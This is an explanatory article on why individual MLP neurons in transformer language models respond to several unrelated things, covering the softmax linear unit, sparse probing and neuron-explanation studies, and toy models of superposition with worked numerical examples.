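# Why single neurons in transformers are hard to interpret, and the softmax linear unit designed to change that

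## Neurons, activations and features in a transformer

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) is an activation function for transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published it in June 2022 in *Softmax Linear Units*. Designers usually choose an activation function to make a network train faster or predict better, but the Anthropic team wanted a network that people would find easier to understand. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out from a trained network's internal numbers what procedure it carries out. In transformers, that effort had stalled at the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feedforward layer. Many of the layer's units, called neurons, respond to several unrelated things, so nobody can explain the layer by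 giving each neuron a label.

### One token through an MLP layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP layer processes each position separately and in the same way, as in the original transformer described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

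Call the vector at one position h. The output of the MLP layer is

W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

and the formula is easiest to follow from the inside out. The matrix W₁ has one row per neuron. Multiplying h by W₁ gives each neuron a single number, a weighted sum of the entries of h, and b₁ shifts that number up or down. The activation function σ then acts on each neuron's number by itself, and the result is the neuron's activation. The matrix W₂ has one column per neuron. The layer multiplies each column by its neuron's activation, adds the columns up, and adds the constant vector b₂.

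Suppose a toy layer has three neurons and a width of two, h is (1, 2), b₁ and b₂ are left out, and the rows of W₁ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The neurons receive 1, 2 and −1. Vaswani and colleagues used the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the activations are 1, 2 and 0. If the columns of W₂ are (0.5, 0), (0, −1) and (3, 3), the output is 1·(0.5, 0) + 2·(0, −1) + 0·(3, 3) = (0.5, −2). The third neuron has by far the largest column but contributes nothing because its activation is zero. Many later transformers use GELU, a smoothed ReLU that stays close to x·sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With GELU, an input of 1 gives about 0.85 and an input of −1 gives about −0.15, so a neuron that is "off" can still have a small nonzero activation.

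The model adds this output to h instead of replacing h with it: (1, 2) + (0.5, −2) = (1.5, 0). Attention layers add their outputs in the same way, so at any depth the vector at a position equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the sum is a large part of what makes transformers open to analysis, since each component's contribution is a separate term.

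Real layers are much bigger than the toy. The original transformer had a width of 512 and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports 96 layers and a width of 12,288, with four times that many neurons, or 49,152, in each MLP layer. The whole model has about 4.7 million neurons, and the two matrices of a single MLP layer hold about 1.2 billion weights.

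Current models often use the gated MLP layer of *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which has three matrices instead of two. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes one such model, from Meta, with a width of 6,656, 52 layers and 19,968 neurons per layer. Each neuron in a gated layer has two rows of incoming weights. The layer computes a weighted sum with each row, passes one sum through the activation function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a researcher cannot tell from either row alone when it will be active. SoLU replaces σ in the plainer two-matrix layer.

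### Why anyone studies activations

The weights of a trained network determine everything it does, but understanding them requires knowing what the activations represent. Olah explains why in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note that came out alongside the SoLU paper. He compares the weights to a compiled program, which lacks the programmer's variable names. The architecture corresponds to the processor that runs the program, and the activations correspond to the contents of memory. Someone who finds the line y = x + 5 in such a program learns nothing from it until they know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight fixes how strongly one activation affects another, but researchers learn nothing from it until they know what the two activations track.

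Researchers have sometimes managed without that knowledge. Anthropic's interpretability team had earlier reverse engineered small transformers made only of attention layers by rewriting them without intermediate activations. This left only the inputs and outputs, which people already understand because they are text. Elhage and colleagues concede that this method does not carry over to MLP layers. The function σ between an MLP layer's two matrix multiplications prevents them from being combined into one.

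The activations therefore need explaining, but there are too many possible combinations to examine each one. If each of the 49,152 neurons in a GPT-3 layer were only on or off, the layer could be in 2 to the power of 49,152 states. A computer's memory also has a huge number of possible states, but programmers can understand it because it is divided into variables that they can study one at a time. Olah hopes that a neural network's activations can likewise be split into parts that make sense separately, so that the work of explaining them grows with the number of parts instead of the number of combinations.

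### Features, directions and axes

Researchers usually call such a part a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word is plural". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Defining features as properties that people can articulate excludes properties that the network uses but people have no word for. Counting any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car", and Olah objects that the first is an arbitrary mixture while the second seems to correspond to something real. He prefers to describe features as the independent units that a representation breaks up into, though he admits this is fuzzier. Barez and colleagues call the property a concept and use "feature" for the corresponding structure inside the network, provided that changing the structure also changes the model's behaviour.

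A feature is commonly thought of as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Researchers found early on that in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", suggesting that one direction represents gender and another royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the idea more generally. They give each feature its own direction and treat the activation vector as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A single neuron is then the special case of a direction along one axis. Barez and colleagues cite representations that need several dimensions or a curved surface, and they treat the idea that features are directions as an approximation that works in some settings.

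If features are directions, there is no reason to expect them to line up with the axes of a word embedding. If all the word vectors are rotated in the same way and the opposite rotation is built into the next matrix, the coordinates change but the model's output does not. The same is true of any invertible matrix and its inverse. The individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and a researcher who wants the gender direction has to construct it, for instance by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man".

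An activation function removes this freedom. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and undoing the rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The results differ because ReLU acts along the axes, and the rotation moves the vector relative to them. Researchers call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues generally reserve the word "neuron" for an axis in such a basis. The hidden vector of an MLP layer has a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not, because layers read from it and add to it through matrices that could absorb any rotation.

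Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested that last claim directly in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a model with a normalisation step that treats all directions alike, then rotated its residual stream at random and adjusted every matrix to match. The model's loss (its average prediction error) had been about 3.02, and the rotation changed it by far less than it varies between training runs that start from different random weights.

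However, the same researchers had observed that in large trained transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if no axis is special. They suspected Adam, the standard rule for updating weights in training, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a small model of 12 million parameters with Adam and again with plain gradient descent with momentum. The outlying coordinates appeared only with Adam. The model is tiny, but the experiment isolates the cause well. The training rule can make some axes of the residual stream special even though the architecture leaves them arbitrary.

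MLP neurons have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes their axes special, so it is plausible that features line up with them. Olah compares this to a processor whose instructions work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte. Similarly, σ can pass or block a feature that has its own neuron without disturbing any other feature. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but it doesn't force features to line up with neurons, so a neuron may have no particular meaning.

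A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Changing its value would push the model's output towards or away from blue things. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The survey's stricter definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour for each of those features.

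We should expect polysemantic neurons under dense coding, in which each feature spreads over many neurons and each neuron serves many features. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with one feature along (2, 1) and another along (1, 2). Each feature activates both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic. A researcher who knows the two directions can still tell that activations of (4, 5) mean a strength of 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. If there is a third feature along (1, 1), the researcher can no longer be certain, because (4, 5) could also mean a strength of 3 for the third feature and 1 for the second. Having more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it is a harder problem than dense coding alone.

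### What "sparse" means

Writers in this field use "sparse" for features, for activations and for weights, often without saying which.

A feature is sparse if it is rare in the data, as Welsh text and mentions of Napoleon are in most English corpora. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses artificial data and controls this kind of sparsity directly by setting the probability that a given feature is zero on a given example. In real language, this sparsity depends on the text, and a network's designer has little control over it.

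Activation sparsity, which SoLU is designed to encourage, means that only a few neurons are active on any one token. Weight sparsity means that most entries in the weight matrices are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Barez and colleagues list imposing either kind of sparsity among the ways to build a network that is easier to interpret.

None of these guarantees another. In the two-neuron layer above, the first feature might occur once in a million tokens and still activate both neurons when it does. A layer with no zero weights can keep most of its neurons off if the entries of b₁ are negative enough. A layer with very few connections can have all its neurons active at once.

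### Softmax and LayerNorm

SoLU relies on two standard operations that transformers already contained. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their total:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

For the list (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Softmax divides each by their total, 11.11, to give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the inputs to (4, 2, 0) changes the shares to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. Larger gaps between the inputs bring the largest input's share closer to 1. Raising one input also lowers the share of every other, whereas ReLU and GELU act on each neuron separately. Vaswani and colleagues used softmax in attention, to set how much each position draws on the others, and at the end of the model, to turn scores for possible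 next tokens into probabilities. Neither use applies softmax to the neurons of an MLP layer.

LayerNorm keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced it to make training faster and more stable. It takes the values across one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation s, the typical distance from the mean:

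LN(x)ᵢ = gᵢ·(xᵢ − μ)/s + bᵢ

The gain gᵢ and the bias bᵢ are numbers that the network learns for each coordinate. Without them, LayerNorm turns the vector (2, 4, 6, 8), which has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). It turns (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224, into the same vector. Ba and colleagues proved that multiplying any input by a positive constant leaves the normalised output unchanged. If every activation in a layer shrinks to a tenth of its size and a LayerNorm follows, the rest of the network therefore receives the same numbers as before.

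## Evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things

In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic cite this example in *Towards Monosemanticity*, along with one from their own language model. They trained that model, which has a single block with 512 MLP neurons, on 100 billion tokens of varied text. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, which have no obvious connection.

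Examples like these show that polysemantic neurons exist, but not how common they are. To estimate that, researchers have to examine neurons they did not pick for their strangeness and decide what counts as a separate meaning. They have decided this differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### Reading what activates a neuron

The most direct method is to run a model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate a neuron most, and ask a person what they share. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) did this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* for a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 of the model's 65,536, and gave graduate students the 25 sentence openings that activated each neuron most. A pattern counted if it appeared in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one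 pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the openings. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

The figure of 3.6 counts patterns, some of which are related. For one neuron in layer 5, the student annotator recorded openings that end with the word "press" and openings about the press or the news as two patterns, though they are clearly related. But the first pattern includes both players who press a button and events at a press conference, which have little in common beyond the spelling of "press". The count therefore overstates mixing in some places and understates it in others. It also rests on a small part of each neuron's activity. The students saw 25 inputs per neuron, but Geva and colleagues found that a typical input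 activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, so an average neuron was active on 10 to 50 percent of all inputs.

Language models now do much of this reading. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that gives a neuron several descriptions instead of one, as earlier tools did. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted the descriptions. Their system lists everything that the texts that most strongly activate a neuron might have in common, splits the list into single conditions, and merges conditions that mean nearly the same thing. This left an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, smaller models from Google and Alibaba. The average did not rise or fall steadily with depth.

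These counts are probably too high, because the system deliberately keeps every plausible cue at the start and counts distinct meanings, which need not be unrelated. Liu and colleagues give causation and the use of prepositions as an example of two separate meanings, but these are much more closely related than Korean and HTTP requests. The descriptions are also only moderately accurate. After several rounds of revision, the activations predicted from them correlated with the real ones at 0.39 to 0.66 on average, depending on the model and layer.

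### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction, starting with a feature and looking for the neurons that carry it. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a feature is present, such as whether the text is French. An ordinary linear probe gives every neuron in a layer a weight, adds up the weighted activations, and predicts that the feature is present if the total passes a threshold. A k-sparse probe does the same with at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 succeeds, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. If probes fail at k = 1 but succeed at k = 3, the information is spread over several neurons.

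Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 4,096 contains about 11 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded neurons whose average activation hardly changed when the feature was present. For small k, they then used an optimisation method that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated the process with fewer neurons each time. They scored each probe from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it detects). They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

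Compound words depend on several polysemantic neurons in the early layers. The team chose 21 pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart, and looked for neurons that were active on the pair but not on either word when paired with a different one. Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

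The model can still recognise such phrases by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", but their other triggers differ. Any one of them may be highly active for another reason, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens that the researchers observed.

Reading only a neuron's strongest examples can be misleading. When the researchers ran the model over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples for the "prime factors" neuron came from German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have thought the neuron had one narrow meaning.

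For features that describe a whole passage, however, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seem to be active almost only on French, on US patent documents, or on code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model is active on it only in Go code. To test whether the model relied on such neurons, the team fixed them at zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2 percent. Removing a neuron barely affected text outside its context. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

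The weights also suggest that neurons that respond to many different phrases are concentrated in the early layers. Such neurons should have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, so that only a close match activates them. The researchers found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but this varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some simple properties of the text were more concentrated in the smallest models. The researchers suspect that larger models split these properties into more specific features. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

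Finding that a feature needs several neurons does not prove that any of them is polysemantic. A model could represent "living female footballer" with three neurons that each respond to only one property, such as being alive, being female or playing football. The compound-word result avoids this problem because the team also looked at what else activated each neuron. They also checked that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. They mixed a layer's activations with a random matrix and trained one-coordinate probes on the result, and these probes did worse than probes on real neurons. The axes of an MLP layer therefore carry some meaning even where no single neuron responds to only one thing.

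### Scoring explanations automatically

Probing requires a labelled dataset for every feature, so it cannot cover a whole model. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to cover all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL by having GPT-4 write a short explanation of each. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on sample texts. An explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

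The OpenAI team found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, but reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Polysemanticity is only one possible cause of a low score. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and the team asked for short ones, which cannot capture complicated behaviour. The scores therefore do not measure what percentage of neurons are polysemantic, but they show that a short label rarely describes a neuron well.

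In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best-explained neurons, sampled from the roughly 1,700 (0.6 percent of the total) whose explanations scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64 percent of the words that fitted its explanation (precision), and only 50 percent of the words that activated it fitted the explanation (recall). The average F1 was 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence but active in another about the Declaration of Independence.

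Huang and colleagues trace the gap to how OpenAI calculated the scores, using only ten texts for each: five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random texts will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed. However, the audit is strict in treating any activation above zero as a response, so a neuron whose weak activations are noisy would do badly even if its strong ones were clean.

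The researchers also tested whether the neurons had the effects their labels imply. For example, the model completes "The year after Y is" correctly for any year Y. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it had for a different year should change the answer to match. Across such tests, they found little or no effect. We would expect this if each feature is spread over many neurons, but also if the model did not use that neuron for the task.

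### Gated neurons

GPT-2 and the Pythia models have the plainer two-matrix MLP layer, but many current models have gated layers. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that a gated neuron multiplies two sums, each of which can be positive or negative, and that the neuron may respond to different things in each of the four sign combinations. They built a tool that shows the strongest examples for each combination separately and ran it on about 20 million tokens of text with OLMo-7B, an open model.

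As an example, Gerstner and Schütze examine a neuron in the last layer whose outgoing weights point towards the word "again". In 67.7 percent of cases, the sum that goes through the activation function (the gate) is positive and the other sum is negative. In the strongest of these cases, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Both sums are negative in 17 percent of cases, and the strongest of these are places where "again" would fit, such as after "once". Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in the other two combinations, which together make up about 15 percent of cases.

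Older tools list a neuron's largest positive activations, and such a list would have missed the "again" cases. The activation function turns a negative gate into a small negative number. Multiplying this by another negative number gives a positive activation, but it is usually modest, so cases where both sums are positive fill the top of the list.

The adverbs and "again" may be connected, although Gerstner and Schütze see no obvious link. When the two sums have opposite signs, the activation is negative and the neuron pushes the model away from "again", which would make sense just before "meanwhile" or "later". On this reading, the neuron has a single function, choosing between "again" and its alternatives, and two of its four sign combinations push that choice in opposite directions. One example cannot show how common such neurons are.

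### How many neurons are clean

The share of neurons judged interpretable depends on the rater and the standard they use. For *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) drew 50 random neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and one of the researchers read the ten texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Six neurons followed a surface pattern such as a particular word, eight followed a broader concept, and 36 had no clear pattern. The interpretable share was therefore 28 percent, close to the 35 percent that raters in the SoLU paper found for an ordinary model, though the two groups used different standards. A neuron without a clear pattern may be polysemantic, or it may follow a pattern that ten texts do not reveal.

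The same researcher also rated 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing where each unit came from. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned features, which are intended to be easier to interpret than neurons. The researcher rated 15 of the 50 features as interpretable, compared with 14 of the 50 neurons. With only one rater and 50 units of each kind, the test could not have detected a moderate difference. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a far larger, automated comparison, in which sparse autoencoder features were much more interpretable than neurons, even when only the most active neurons were included.

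Automated scores may not settle the disagreement. Ye and colleagues also had a language model summarise what activates each unit and then predict its activity on new text. The predictions scored 0.71 for trained neurons, 0.78 for sparse autoencoder features, and 0.68 for neurons in a layer with random, untrained weights. If untrained neurons score almost as high as trained ones, a score of 0.71 is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning. The gap between trained and untrained neurons was wider in Llama-3.1-8B, with scores of 0.75 and 0.66.

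### One unfamiliar feature or several

All of these judgements depend on what people, or language models trained on human text, recognise as one thing. Citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean may share a property that matters for predicting text but that nobody has thought of. The OpenAI team raised this possibility for the neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain, and Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept explicitly includes concepts with no natural human description. Some neurons have several triggers but plainly one subject, such as a neuron that is active on knives, forks and spoons. Gurnee and colleagues call such neurons faceted instead of polysemantic, but admit that nobody has a formal test for whether triggers share a meaning.

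Sometimes an apparent mixture turns out to be one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were section headings. Titles and headings together make a coherent feature, so the researchers' initial label was too narrow.

A broader label should let us predict how the neuron responds to new inputs, especially ones that the narrower labels would not suggest. Fitting the examples already collected is not enough, because any label can do that with a long enough list of exceptions. If "titles and headings" is right, the neuron should also respond to the chapter titles of a novel, which the label "scientific papers" would not lead us to test. We can't think of a comparable description for the four-topic neuron, but one may exist.

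A neuron's effects can help show whether it represents one feature or several. A neuron in a plain MLP layer pushes the residual stream in the same direction whatever activated it. That push should be useful in much the same way each time if the neuron represents one feature. If it represents several, part of the push will be wrong for any given text, and other neurons will have to correct it. The "social security" neurons fit the second case, since each gives an ambiguous signal that the others resolve. Barez and colleagues require a polysemantic neuron to affect the model's behaviour for each of its triggers. This test rules out responses that have no effect on that behaviour, but it does not distinguish one broad feature from two narrow ones, since both would pass.

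Researchers could also retrain the same architecture from different random weights. Groupings that reflect something real about language should reappear more often than accidental ones.

The phrase neurons in early layers have so many arbitrary triggers that it is hard to argue the triggers share a hidden feature. Using one neuron for several unrelated things also has an obvious benefit, because it lets a model represent more things than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that GPT-3 has probably learned the names of more people than it has neurons.

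## Why training packs more features than neurons into a layer

A model can use an enormous number of features to predict text well, but nearly all of them are absent from any given token. The superposition hypothesis, the most influential explanation of polysemantic neurons, starts from these two facts. A layer with m neurons has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. But if training gives features directions that are only close to perpendicular, the layer can represent far more than m features, with some error when they overlap. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so some neurons must respond to several.

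### Room for extra directions

If two lines in a plane are perpendicular, any third line lies within 45 degrees of one of them. With more dimensions, there is room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, and for a given small tolerance their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the AI forum LessWrong, such directions are easy to construct, because setting every coordinate to +1 or −1 at random usually works. In 10,000 dimensions, two vectors chosen this way typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.01, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

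Even a small overlap causes interference. When one feature is active, a reading along another feature's direction picks up a false signal, here about 1 percent as strong as a real one. If 100 features are active, their false signals partly cancel and add up to about 10 percent of a real signal. If 10,000 are active, the total is about as large as a real signal. A layer can therefore hold a huge number of features only if few are active at once.

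How many features can be active at once depends on how the rest of the network reads them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that if a single linear map must read every combination of k active features, the layer's width has to grow nearly with the square of k. With a method that searches for the few features that best explain the activations, the width has to grow only in proportion to k. In both cases, the required width depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm.

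### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks and artificial data in which they knew every feature. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into a vector h with only m entries and then tries to restore them:

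h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction. The reading for feature i therefore contains xᵢ times the squared length of Wᵢ, plus xⱼ times the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ for every other feature j. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

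L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

We can think of x as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, and h as the activations of the smaller network researchers actually have.

Without the ReLU, the network never stores more than m features. It keeps the m most important ones, because interference from any extra feature would increase the loss more than storing that feature would reduce it. The ReLU changes this by setting negative readings to zero. Suppose only feature j is present, with a value of 1. The error on an absent feature i is then Iᵢ·ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ)², which is zero if the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative and bᵢ is zero. A negative bᵢ also removes the error from small positive overlaps, but it lowers the reading of feature i when that feature is present, so the network has to make Wᵢ longer to compensate.

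In one experiment, the team gave networks 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 70 percent as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and did not represent the rest. When features were rarer, networks also stored extra features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. When features were rarest, none had a dimension to itself. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions followed the same pattern.

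### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, in which two equally important features A and B share one dimension, shows why rarity matters. A points in the direction +1 and B in the direction −1, so h = A − B, and the network reads A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). If A is 0.8 and B is absent, h is 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If B is 0.6 and A is absent, h is −0.6 and the readings are 0 and 0.6, also correct. The readings are wrong only when both features are present. For example, if A is 0.8 and B is 0.6, h is 0.2 and the readings are 0.2 and 0.

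Both readings are then off by 0.6, the smaller of the two values. With any other pair, both readings are also off by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so sharing adds an average of 2 × 1/6 × p² = p²/3 to the total squared error.

Alternatively, the network could store A perfectly and always guess the mean of B, which is p/2. The cost is the variance of B, or p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is cheaper when

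p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

which simplifies to p < 4/7. If each feature is present in 5 percent of inputs, sharing costs about 0.0008 and dropping B costs about 0.016, some 19 times as much. For rarer features the ratio is close to 1/p, so at one input in a thousand, dropping B is about a thousand times as costly.

This advantage depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reading of h leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. These two halves add up to the full variance of one feature, so with a linear reading, sharing would leave exactly as much variance unexplained as dropping B.

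The threshold of 4/7 is specific to this set-up. If B is only a tenth as important as A, the threshold is 0.16. Shi and colleagues use features that are either 0 or 1 and have the network output zero for the dropped one, so the loss is 2p² for sharing and p for dropping, and the threshold is 1/2. If the network output the mean instead, the threshold would be 1/3. In every version, the loss from sharing falls with the square of p, while the loss from dropping a feature falls only in proportion to p.

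Elhage and colleagues compared calculations like these with trained networks. They varied how often the features occurred and how important B was relative to A, trained ten networks for each setting, and recorded whether B was missing, shared the dimension or occupied it alone. The outcome switched abruptly as the settings changed, as we would expect if training settles on whichever arrangement has the lower loss. But the calculation covers only the obvious arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath worked out the exact loss for a version without b and found another regime, in which two common and important features point in the same direction.

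### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more dimensions, networks have more ways to share. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important features with 30 dimensions and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other feature scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

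The scores clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a regular shape. Besides the pairs, there were triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8), which are cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees. In a triangle, three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, so any two directions have a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is present with strength t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If all three are present with equal strength, they cancel and h is zero, as it is when none are present.

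*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats such fractions as a limited resource that training divides among features. In its simplified model, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the fractions add up to at most m, important features receive whole dimensions, and unimportant ones receive none. Features of middling importance can share dimensions, but only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is present with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the earlier model's 4/7 only by coincidence, since the two models differ, but both favour sharing once features are absent often enough.

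In real data, some features often occur together and others rarely do. When Elhage and colleagues created pairs of features that never occurred together, the networks represented them in opposite directions, and they represented features that always occurred together in perpendicular directions if there was room. This may be why the triggers of a polysemantic neuron often look unrelated. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, rarely appear together, so one neuron can respond to both with little confusion.

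Putting features that rarely appear together into the same neuron also weakens one test of whether the neuron's triggers share a hidden meaning. The test is to retrain the model and see whether the same grouping returns. But the same features rarely appear together in the data in every training run, so training could group them each time even if they are unrelated.

### What an activation function changes

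The networks so far have no activation function on the hidden vector h, so h has no privileged basis. They show superposition, but we can't use them to study neurons. Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer creates a privileged basis and rules out the trick with A and B. If h = ReLU(A − B), feature B on its own gives h = 0 and is lost. A nonnegative feature with its own neuron passes through the ReLU unchanged. The ReLU therefore favors one feature per neuron, but the shortage of neurons creates pressure for features to share them.

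A layer can still pack in extra features by giving each one several neurons. Suppose there are four neurons and six features, each either 0 or 1, and each feature activates a different pair of neurons. To read the feature on neurons 1 and 2, a later layer adds their activations, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. That feature gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The feature on neurons 1 and 3 gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the feature on neurons 3 and 4 gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Each neuron is active for three features, yet all six features are readable as long as only one is present. If the features on neurons 1 and 2 and on neurons 3 and 4 are both present, all four neurons are active and all six readings are 1. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs it could assign to features. The Pythia neurons that share the phrase "social security" work similarly, since their sum identifies the phrase even though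 each neuron is ambiguous.

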